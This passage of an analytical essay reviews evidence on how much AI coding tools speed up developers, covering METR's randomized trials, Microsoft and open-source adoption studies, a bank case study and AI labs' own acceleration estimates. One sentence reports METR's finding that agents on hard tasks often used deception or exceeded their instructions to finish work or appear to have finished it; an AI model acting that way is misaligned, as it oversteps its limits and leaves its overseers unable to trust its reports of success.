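The interval also doesn't account for how much the result might vary with other developers and projects. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that the effect of AI varies between trials about as much as effects do in medicine and economics. It put the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 percent, with plausible results ranging from 55 percent less time to almost three times as long. The range is wide largely because of that assumption, and nobody knows whether it suits programming. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not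 to assume that the 19 percent slowdown applies to all AI-assisted work, even with the models of early 2025.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five of them, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the other ten.

Two of the five concern how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on tasks they were more familiar with, and they said it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. As an invented example, if a newcomer would need an hour to locate a bug and an agent finds it in five minutes, the newcomer saves 55 minutes. A maintainer who already knows which file to open saves almost nothing, and still has to explain the problem to the agent and check its change.

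The size and complexity of the projects also seem to have made AI less useful. Its suggestions were often poor. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of them, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code. The remaining cause is that developers were overoptimistic about AI. They didn't have to use it on any task and could have stopped if they had realised it was slowing them down, but they expected it to help.

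The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent some of their time writing prompts, reviewing the results and waiting for the AI, and they were idle slightly more often. Waiting took only about 4 percent of their time, so instant answers would have removed roughly a quarter of the slowdown. The models' speed therefore wasn't the main problem.

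Critics often attribute the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, since only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this unclear. Developers who had used Cursor were slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use, but these comparisons split 16 people into even smaller groups. Becker and colleagues had better grounds for rejecting some other explanations. The developers mostly used the best models then available, and only three of 54 recordings showed someone using AI when they shouldn't have.

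Developers also wrote 47 percent more lines of code for tasks of the same forecast length when they could use AI. Some of the extra code may have been useful, such as added tests, in which case completion time alone makes AI look worse than it was. It is equally possible that developers did the same work in more lines. They gave mixed reports on whether AI made their tasks grow.

### How fast it felt

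Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, a speedup of about 1.3x. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20 percent, or 1.25x. Experts who had read a description of the trial were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted 39 percent less time and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent less, both speedups of about 1.6x.

The developers' estimate after the trial was therefore too high by a factor of about 1.5. They misjudged the difference that AI made, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

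That is harder to judge, because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time, though Becker and colleagues found no firm evidence for that. The measured times also came from the developers' own notes, but writing down how long a task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken, and the researchers could compare the notes with the recordings.

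In a more recent survey, published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers to estimate how much AI increased the speed of their work and how much it increased its value. Speed is how much less time tasks take, while METR (2026) defines value by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median estimate was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, and METR sees reasons to doubt that even the gains in value are that large.

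Dividing these answers by 1.5 wouldn't properly correct them, because the workers and the tools were different. The same is true of Kling's estimate that his two-week port of Ladybird's JavaScript code would have taken "multiple months" by hand. If he overestimated the speedup by the same factor as the developers in the trial, the port was still nearly three times as fast as manual work, and perhaps much faster. But the developers were judging tasks of an hour or two, and a guess about months of work could be further off in either direction.

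### The second trial

In August 2025, METR started another trial to see how the effect was changing as the tools improved. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common, whereas the first trial had mostly tested an editor with AI features.

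METR reported these changes in time, from which the speedups follow:

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

A negative number means that the work took less time, so both groups in the second trial were faster with AI. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as another slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts claiming that the new research showed an 18 percent boost in productivity, although METR had said that the data weren't reliable enough to support a result. The arithmetic in those posts was also wrong, because someone who takes 18 percent less time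 on a task can do 22 percent more work in an hour.

Both intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear gain. The estimated effect of AI went from a 19 percent slowdown for the original 16 developers to an 18 percent speedup for the ten who returned, though the intervals for the two trials overlap slightly. If those ten had already been doing better with AI than the other six, the real change would be smaller.

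The new developers' measured gain was surprisingly small, at only 4 percent, even though some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help much more. The two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. Which tasks the developers were willing to put into the trial may also have affected the result.

### People and tasks that stayed out

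Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said in surveys that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer reported avoiding issues where "AI can finish things in just 2 hours" but the same work would take 20 hours by hand.

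METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. A developer might accept a tedious day without AI for $150 an hour, but not for $50. METR thinks the main reason was developers' growing confidence in AI, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

To see how missing tasks affect the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, eight take 9 hours each and two take 2 hours each.

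| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Change in time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 100 hours | 76 hours | −24% | 1.32x |
| The eight that the developer submits | 80 hours | 72 hours | −10% | 1.11x |

The developer withholds the two tasks that would be most painful without AI, so most of the gain is missing from the data. The coin toss can't correct this because it only decides what happens to tasks already in the trial. Recruiting more developers who made the same choice would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

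METR says that developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. This can distort the result even more. For example, suppose half the tasks take 2 hours by hand and half take 6, and AI halves the time for all of them. The average with AI is 2 hours. If the developers abandon every 6-hour task that they have to do by hand, the average without AI is also 2 hours, so a true speedup of 2x looks like no speedup. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take, as the first trial did, would correct much of this, but it can't correct for tasks that developers never submitted.

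METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the real effect for these developers, but notes that only a minority of people and tasks seem to be missing from the trial, which limits the bias. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support for both points. It estimated a speedup of 6 percent across the whole trial and 12 percent for the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they kept back probably had above-average gains. But if those gains were closer to 12 percent than to the tenfold saving in the quotation, including them would not have changed the overall figure much.

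TFD also estimated a 25 percent speedup for the developer who gained the most. That is modest for the best result among 57 people, but the heaviest AI users may never have joined the study.

The results may also be biased in the other direction. The LessWrong post *cyborg evals* argues that programmers have become so dependent on AI that they now work more slowly without it than they used to. In its example, a task that took people 8 hours without AI in 2024 now takes them 20. If a developer with an agent finishes that task in 5 hours, a trial today would find a speedup of 4x, but the speedup over 2024 would be only 1.6x. A company deciding whether to take agents away from its current staff needs the first number, while someone comparing Ginux with kernels written ten years ago needs the second. METR's small measured gains suggest that this effect was not large in its second trial, at least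 for the tasks that developers agreed to do by hand.

### Keeping time while several agents work

In early 2025, developers who used AI usually stayed at the screen while it worked. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so many developers start one on a task and do something else in the meantime. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they no longer knew how much time to record.

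Suppose a task would take an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, leaves the agent to work for an hour, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. If developers record only their own time, the task took 25 minutes and the speedup is 2.4x. If they record the total time, it took 85 minutes and the speedup is 0.7x. The first figure measures how much of the developer's time the agent saves, and the second measures how much sooner or later the task is finished. A trial doesn't measure either one if some developers record their own time and others record the total.

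These two measures differ greatly for the builders of the new browsers and kernels. Ginux took less calendar time than Rašić's browser, eleven days against seven weeks. But Kurtzer had to keep intervening, and Rašić may well have spent fewer hours of his own.

METR found other problems that it considered less serious than the missing people and tasks. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they had used AI. Others said they now chose different kinds of work because agents were good at it.

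### Two models on the same task

METR suggested fixing the method by running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, or giving everyone the same task. It published a pilot of the last idea in November 2026.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote Anthropic's C compiler, or Fable 5, a newer model that wrote the first version of Suiche's Windows-like kernel. Each participant had eight hours of active human time.

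Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. METR reports this as a speedup of 1.8x (8/4.4 ≈ 1.8).

The pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, and no participant worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than by hand. Opus 4.6 might have doubled their speed or barely changed it, and the result would still be 1.8x. It also doesn't make sense to multiply this figure by the 1.22x from the second trial, because the people and the work were different and the developers in that trial mostly used models older than Opus 4.6. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate is separate from the 1.8x because it measures the models' progress rather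 than developers' hours.

The design avoids most of what went wrong in the second trial. METR chooses the tasks, so participants can't keep any back, and both groups get an AI model, so nobody has a reason to refuse. Counting active human time also settles what to record while an agent works alone.

But the result comes from a single task, and one that suits agents well, because a program can measure within minutes whether each attempt made the script faster. A different task might have shown a much larger or smaller difference between the two models. A 1.8x speedup also doesn't mean that the final scripts ran 1.8 times as fast. The first few changes in this kind of work often bring most of the improvement, so the Fable 5 group could have been far ahead after four hours and only slightly ahead after eight. The pilot was meant to try out the method, and METR published it as a research note,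 which gets less review than its other research.

### Why none of this measures building a system from nothing

The developers in the 2025 trial worked on tasks of up to two hours in code whose structure, libraries and testing methods had been chosen long before. Much of the difficulty of building a new browser or kernel lies in making those choices and finding out months later that some were wrong, as Lin did with FastRender's first architecture. A two-hour task or a single script is too small for such mistakes to show up.

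The gains from AI may well be larger in a new project, where developers don't have the maintainers' main advantage over AI, which was five years' experience with the code. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their results were consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects and unfamiliar code. The second trial included some newer projects, but its tasks were still individual changes to them.

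Conversely, agents could save months at the start that the team later loses because the code is badly structured. None of METR's trials followed the code long enough to detect this.

Measuring a speedup also requires knowing how long the work would take without AI. METR's developers could have done any of their tasks by hand, but Şenol probably couldn't have written VibeOS that way, and embedding-shapes probably couldn't have written the three-day browser. Their time without AI would have to include learning the subject first. If they would never have finished, one could call the speedup infinite, but that would follow mostly from how speedup is defined, and we would learn little about the software from it.

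People also choose different work when they have agents. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ greatly. Suppose an agent helps a developer make a tool in 4 hours that would have taken 40 by hand. The speedup on that task is 10x. But if the tool is worth only about as much as 5 hours of the developer's old work, which is why nobody had made it before, the gain in value is 1.25x. SWB may be an example. Rašić would have needed a very long time to write a browser by hand, but he almost certainly would not have done it, and he already had browsers that worked.

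METR has also tested agents working alone on large programs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as reimplementing existing programs. These tests, which include the MirrorCode benchmark, are much closer to what Carlini's agents did with a C compiler than anything in the randomized trials, but they measure what agents can finish rather than how much time a team saves. METR also found that on hard tasks agents often used deception or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or seem to have finished it, so someone has to check the successes.

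A randomized trial on a whole browser would be impractical. If five engineers without AI needed four years, roughly as long as Ladybird took to reach its alpha, they would work about 40,000 hours. At the $150 an hour that METR first paid, one browser would cost $6 million, and a trial would need several. By the time the engineers finished, the AI tools used by the other group would be four years out of date.

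Testing smaller pieces is more realistic. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests giving people fixed tasks such as writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would take 80 hours without AI. It estimates that running 50 tasks, averaging an hour each with AI, would cost about $10,000 for each new model. An interpreter is part of a browser, and the task starts from scratch. To save money, however, the proposal would estimate the time without AI rather than measure it. This brings back a version of the problem with OpenAI's one-tenth estimate, although people who haven't done the work with an agent may have less reason to exaggerate. Having ten developers write the interpreter by hand would take about 800 hours in total and cost $120,000 at METR's original rate. That is a lot for one task but very little compared with what Cursor probably spent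 on FastRender.

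## What company and open-source data show about output

METR timed a few dozen developers on single tasks. Companies can instead count what thousands of developers finish over several months, without asking anyone to give up AI. But these counts are as rough a measure as Ladybird's pull requests, and they rise whether developers work faster or just work longer hours.

### Code suggestions before agents

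The best-known company experiments covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. Cui and colleagues randomly assigned access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. Developers with Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto et al., 2026) reports that junior developers in these experiments gained most, while senior developers who already knew their code gained little or nothing measurable. That fits METR's first trial, in which experienced maintainers were slower with AI.

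Even experiments this large leave some doubt. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists an earlier paper from Cui's team among those that found no significant change in merged pull requests. The experiments are also mostly of historical interest now, because developers with Copilot still wrote the program themselves. The 26 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about someone who directs an agent and writes no code.

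### Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents

In early 2026, Microsoft gave many of its engineers access to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, who work at Microsoft, used usage logs and personnel records to follow tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April. The engineers were not randomly assigned to use the agents, so the results depend a good deal on who chose to use them.

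For that question, the researchers looked only at Copilot CLI and at engineers who could have tried it. The strongest predictor was whether an engineer's colleagues used the agent. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216 percent higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used it than if none had. That would raise a 2 percent weekly chance to about 6 percent. Engineers may have copied their colleagues, but similar people also tend to work together, and some managers may have told their teams to use the agent.

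Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week were more likely to try the agent and to keep using it than those who had created none. The most junior engineers were slightly less likely to try it. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated the agent's effect on output, because users tended to be people who were already coding more.

To avoid this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated how many pull requests the users would have merged without agents. The users were active engineers who had used either agent in the week of 5 January. The researchers sorted engineers who never used either one into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day. They fitted a statistical model to the previous 461 days to capture how the users' output rose and fell with that of the ten groups, for example around holidays. They then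 used the model to project the users' output over the next 115 days and compared the projection with what the users actually merged.

The users merged 24 percent more pull requests than the model projected, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. If their hours and the size of their pull requests stayed the same, they worked 1.24 times as fast, which would let five engineers do the work of about six. The users had already had AI in their code editors for years, so the estimate covers only the additional effect of the agents.

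The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April. The intervals for the two periods overlap so much that this isn't clear evidence of a decline.

The researchers checked their method by using a false rollout date of 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1 percent, with an interval of about 10 percentage points either way, so the method doesn't seem to find gains where there were none. But the check can't rule out that some engineers began using an agent in January because they were about to start a coding-heavy project.

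The choice of comparison group may also inflate the result. The group included only engineers who never tried an agent, and those who began coding more in the spring had more reason to try one. The engineers left in the group may therefore have been coding less than before. The October check would probably miss this because it covers a period before most engineers had started using the agents.

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In simplified form, the model was

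expected pull requests = engineer's usual rate × effect of that week × effect of days spent using an agent

Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 percent more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Part of the 50 percent reflects how much coding people did that week rather than a productivity gain from the agent. Someone who spends a week in planning meetings, for example, will neither use a coding agent nor merge much code. The researchers treat the result as an association because heavier use may also coincide with easier tasks.

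Engineers had 25 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI at all, compared with 11 percent more for Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's own systems better. The gap is weak evidence about the underlying models, because Copilot can also run Anthropic's models. The researchers used mostly Claude models in Copilot to write their analysis code and the first draft of their paper.

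METR's point that people choose different work when they have agents probably applies here too. In a Microsoft survey, one engineer described splitting a huge test project into five files, a change they would never have taken on before.

### Open-source projects that adopted agents

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared whole projects on GitHub, the main website for open-source code. They dated each project's adoption of agents to the month of its first pull request from an agent, and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests. Most adopted agents in the spring or summer of 2025.

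They matched each project with up to three others that had the same main programming language and similar recent activity. Then they estimated

effect = change in adopting projects − change in similar projects without agents

For example, if adopting projects went from 100 commits a month to 150 while similar projects went from 100 to 110, the effect would be 40 commits a month. Subtracting the change in similar projects removes trends that both groups share, such as a drop in commits each December.

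The results differed greatly between projects where agents were the first visible AI tool and projects where people had already used AI in their code editors. The ranges in this table are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Agents came first | AI editors came first |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with agents | 401 | 117 |
| Change in monthly commits | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
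| Change in lines added | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents add little once a project has already gained from AI editors. They may be right, but the projects where AI editors came first were also larger, typically with 740 pull requests compared with 122 in the other group. Larger projects may take longer to review and accept changes. The researchers also identified AI editors by their configuration files, so they would have missed anyone who used an AI editor without leaving such a file in the project.

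Both groups were unusually active in the month they adopted agents. Where agents came first, commits were about 111 percent higher than expected that month. Agents probably didn't cause all of this increase, since a developer who sets aside a few weeks for a neglected project may well try an agent at the same time. That group's gain was smaller in later months but lasted through the six months studied. The other group's gain soon disappeared, and by the sixth month its commits were about 35 percent lower than expected. Agents seem unlikely to have caused such a large drop. The matching may have been poor, since only 73 projects were available for comparison.

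Microsoft's engineers had also used AI in their editors before they got agents, but their estimated gain was 24 percent. That is just outside the range for the open-source projects where AI editors came first, so the two results conflict less than they appear to from the estimates alone (24 and 3 percent). Microsoft's engineers also had newer models. The Microsoft estimate covers only people who chose to use an agent, whereas a project's commits include those of contributors who never used one.

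### One engineer in place of four

Neither study comes close to showing that one person can do the work of a team. The closest published case in an existing company system is from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. Vilas Boas and colleagues describe how one engineer there directed AI agents to build a product that the bank had planned for a team of four.

The product lets people without an account at the bank sign documents digitally. It has four back-end services and one user interface. It had to work with the bank's older systems and meet the bank's regulatory requirements. The engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with this part of the bank's technology.

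One agent turned the product's goals into short descriptions of what users should be able to do. Devin, a commercial coding agent, read all nine of the project's code repositories and drafted detailed specifications. The engineer then used GitHub Copilot to write the parts that contained the bank's business rules, checking each result, and left routine work such as message queues to Devin. Vague specifications led to unusable code from both tools. The most common cause of rework was agents breaking an undocumented rule in an older system.

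The engineer delivered all five planned features in nine weeks during August and September 2025. The plan had called for four people over 18 weeks. Vilas Boas and colleagues put the staffing cost at 60,000 reais instead of 492,000, with the AI tools adding 5,000 to 7,000 reais.

How large a speedup this represents depends on the baseline:

| Basis of comparison | Team of four | One engineer | Implied speedup |
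|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 72 engineer-weeks | 9 engineer-weeks | 8x |
| The team's earlier pace, for five features | 48 to 60 engineer-weeks | 9 engineer-weeks | 5x to 7x |
| Hours per complexity point, as published | 8.93 | 2.2 | 4x |
| Hours per complexity point, from the project's records | 8.93 | 0.46 | 19x |

The team's earlier pace is a better baseline than the plan, which seems to have allowed more time than the work needed. The team had previously delivered four or five features in 12 weeks, so it would probably have needed 12 to 15 weeks for these five. By that measure, the engineer finished 25 to 40 percent sooner, rather than the 50 percent implied by the plan.

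The complexity points are best ignored. Vilas Boas and colleagues report a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per point as a 51 percent reduction, but it is 75 percent. Elsewhere in their paper, 2.20 is the number of points completed per hour, so they may have confused the two units. The 8.93 figure doesn't fit the plan either, because at that rate the project's 890 points would take almost 8,000 hours, more than twice what four people could work in 18 weeks. In addition, an AI system assigned the points from written descriptions that another AI agent had helped to produce.

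A gain of 5x to 7x would still be far larger than any in the Microsoft or open-source data. But the engineer was also one of the researchers and chose which results to extract from the bank's records. No second team built the same product without AI, and the five features may have been easier than the squad's earlier ones. Successful cases are also more likely to become papers. Vilas Boas and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and expect newer models to do better than those available in 2025.

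"One person" also leaves out an accessibility specialist who approved every feature and a reviewer who tested each one before release. A piece of work took 15 to 20 days to get through the whole process, and that time didn't fall as the engineer completed more work. The researchers think the approvals, rather than the coding, determined how long it took.

They don't recommend the arrangement as a normal way of working, because the project would be in trouble if its only engineer left. They would prefer two engineers and a part-time product specialist, but haven't tested that. They also limit their claim to well-specified work with a settled design, in a field the engineer already knows. A new browser doesn't have a settled design.

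### Why the results are hard to combine

Results from studies of AI coding assistants can't be meaningfully averaged because the studies measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports and found 187 different measures of productivity or closely related outcomes. A typical study used about five of them.

Studies that use the same word may measure different things. Some researchers timed how long a task took, while others asked developers to estimate the percentage of time they had saved or whether they agreed that they worked faster. For pull requests, some measured the time until a reviewer approved the change and others the time until it was merged. Wittig and colleagues could therefore usually compare only whether results improved or worsened, not by how much.

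The main results in this section have the same problem:

| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Tasks completed per developer | Developers without Copilot, chosen at random | +26% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Merged pull requests per engineer | A projection from non-users | +24% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Commits per project | Similar projects without agents | +36% or +3% |
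| Vilas Boas and colleagues | Engineer-weeks for five features | The same team's earlier pace | 5x to 7x |

Counts of tasks, pull requests and commits can't be meaningfully averaged together, because a task may need several pull requests, and each of those may contain many commits. An agent that commits after every small step would raise the number of commits without finishing more tasks.

How researchers measure productivity also affects whether they find a gain. Wittig and colleagues classified 167 results from studies that set out to measure productivity. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71 percent were positive, compared with 55 percent of those based on objective data. Some survey questions can't distinguish a loss from no change, because a developer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean either. The review's percentages are only a rough guide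 because it counts several results from some papers, but the pattern matches the overestimates in METR's first trial.

The studies also differ in which other influences they cover. Of the 44 in total, including experience and task difficulty, 21 appear only in METR's first trial. An average across all the studies would mix junior developers on short exercises with experts on their own projects, and wouldn't predict the gain for either group.

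### How often OpenAI's agents finish their tasks

AI companies have data on some of the heaviest users of coding agents, their own researchers. In *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March.

Results varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Inference code has to be both correct and fast on particular hardware, so this work is closer than monitoring to writing a kernel or a browser engine.

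A success rate isn't a speedup, but a simple example can relate them. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher spends 20 minutes giving it to an agent and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The average time in hours is then

1/3 + 3 × (1 − success rate)

This comes to 2.6 hours at March's 23 percent, a speedup of 1.1x, and 2 hours at October's 46 percent, a speedup of 1.5x. The speedup would be 3.1x for monitoring work and 1.2x for inference code. The real gains could be larger, since a failed attempt may leave useful code and a little guidance may be enough to make it succeed. They could also be smaller if researchers accept wrong results and lose time later because of them.

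OpenAI controls all the data and decides what counts as success. It described its method in September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The method may have changed by November, and no outsider has checked either set of figures.

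The tasks may also have changed. Researchers decide what to give the agents, and they probably hand over harder work as the agents improve. The rise from 23 to 46 percent would then understate the improvement. If researchers instead got better at choosing suitable tasks, the rise would overstate the improvement.

Few small teams could afford to work this way. By the time of the November post, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. Twenty days at that rate would cost $48,000, six times the reported cost of Ginux.

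### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Staff from METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied unpublished figures on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

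METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models improve, using an index that combines their scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the data are analysed, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

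The index doesn't measure how much each employee gets done. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because researchers who work faster need more computing power for their experiments, and Anthropic had good reason to provide it. He uses a formula in which

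progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI. Doubling labour alone would speed up progress by only 1.46x. Doubling the speed of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stayed the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubled. The exponents are assumptions, but the example shows that the same 2x speedup could come from very different increases in labour.

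Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR writes that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

An earlier case shows why the missing evidence matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it had plausibly passed that level. After reading the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

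Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. A small team outside the company can use only public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from those models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump in the spring of 2026 and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

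## Review, security and maintenance after the code is written

At Itaú Unibanco, approvals rather than coding probably determined how long work took to reach users. Besides writing code, the few developers on a small team have to decide what to build, test it, release it and repair it for as long as people use it.

### What faster writing does to the whole job

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, applies to any job made up of separate parts. If one part takes up a share p of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

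1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If writing code is 30 percent of the work and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, the speedup would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a faster model would add little.

The 30 percent is an assumption, and the real share depends on the job. Someone making a demonstration can skip most of the other work. If writing and testing take 95 percent of the time on a hobby project and both become ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 6.9 times as fast. This may be one reason the new browsers and kernels seem to show much larger gains than the data from companies.

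Agents can also test, debug and review. The next table uses these assumed shares of time: 25 percent for testing and debugging, 15 percent for review, and 30 percent for other work, such as design, meetings and helping users.

| What agents speed up | Time left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, 10x | 73% | 1.37x |
| Writing, 10x; testing and debugging, 5x | 53% | 1.89x |
| Writing, 10x; testing and debugging, 5x; review, 3x | 43% | 2.33x |
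| All three, with no time left | 30% | 3.33x |

With these shares, a team could get a tenfold speedup like the one OpenAI's engineers estimated only if design, meetings and support also took a third of the time they do now, or less.

The formula also assumes that the other parts of the job don't take longer. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code for tasks of similar size. If the extra code makes review take 50 percent longer, the 1.37x in the first row falls to 1.24x.

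Delays can grow much faster than the workload. If reviewers can handle 20 changes a week and agents help people submit 40, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, a new change waits ten weeks for review. Linux has had some of this trouble. According to Rudra (2026), in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*, Torvalds told an audience in Prague that AI was improving the code but the load on maintainers had become a real problem.

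### Code quality after projects adopt agents

Agarwal and colleagues measured code quality as well as output in the open-source projects that adopted agents. They used SonarQube, which scans code without running it, flags likely mistakes and calculates *cognitive complexity*, a score that rises when code has many nested conditions and loops. They again compared each project's change with the change in similar projects without agents, adjusting for the amount of code. The ranges below are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

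| | Agents came first | AI editors came first |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +8% (−1% to +18%) | −1% (−11% to +11%) |

Duplication hardly changed, so copied code doesn't seem to be the main problem. The code in the projects that already used AI editors became more complex, without a lasting increase in commits.

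However, complexity in those projects was already higher than expected two months before their first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the excess. The evidence is better for the projects where agents came first. Their complexity was 21 percent above expected in the month they adopted agents and about 49 percent above expected five months later. Neither complexity nor the number of warnings measures how many bugs users ran into. Most of these projects also adopted the agents of mid-2025.

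Complex code can also slow later work. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by He and colleagues of open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor. Warnings rose by 30 percent and complexity by 41 percent, and the lower quality slowed development after an initial burst of speed. The paper also cites research by Xu and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards. Experienced core developers did most of that rework, and a small expert team has nobody else to do it.

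Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then asked whether written instructions for agents make a difference. They sorted projects into four levels by the files added to guide AI tools. Projects at the first level had none, and those at the second had rules, coding standards or descriptions of the design. The third level added reusable commands or agents with particular roles, and the fourth had workflows that coordinate several agents. The researchers developed this scale on 441 private code repositories from 27 companies and applied it to nearly all of the 518 open-source projects that Agarwal's team had studied.

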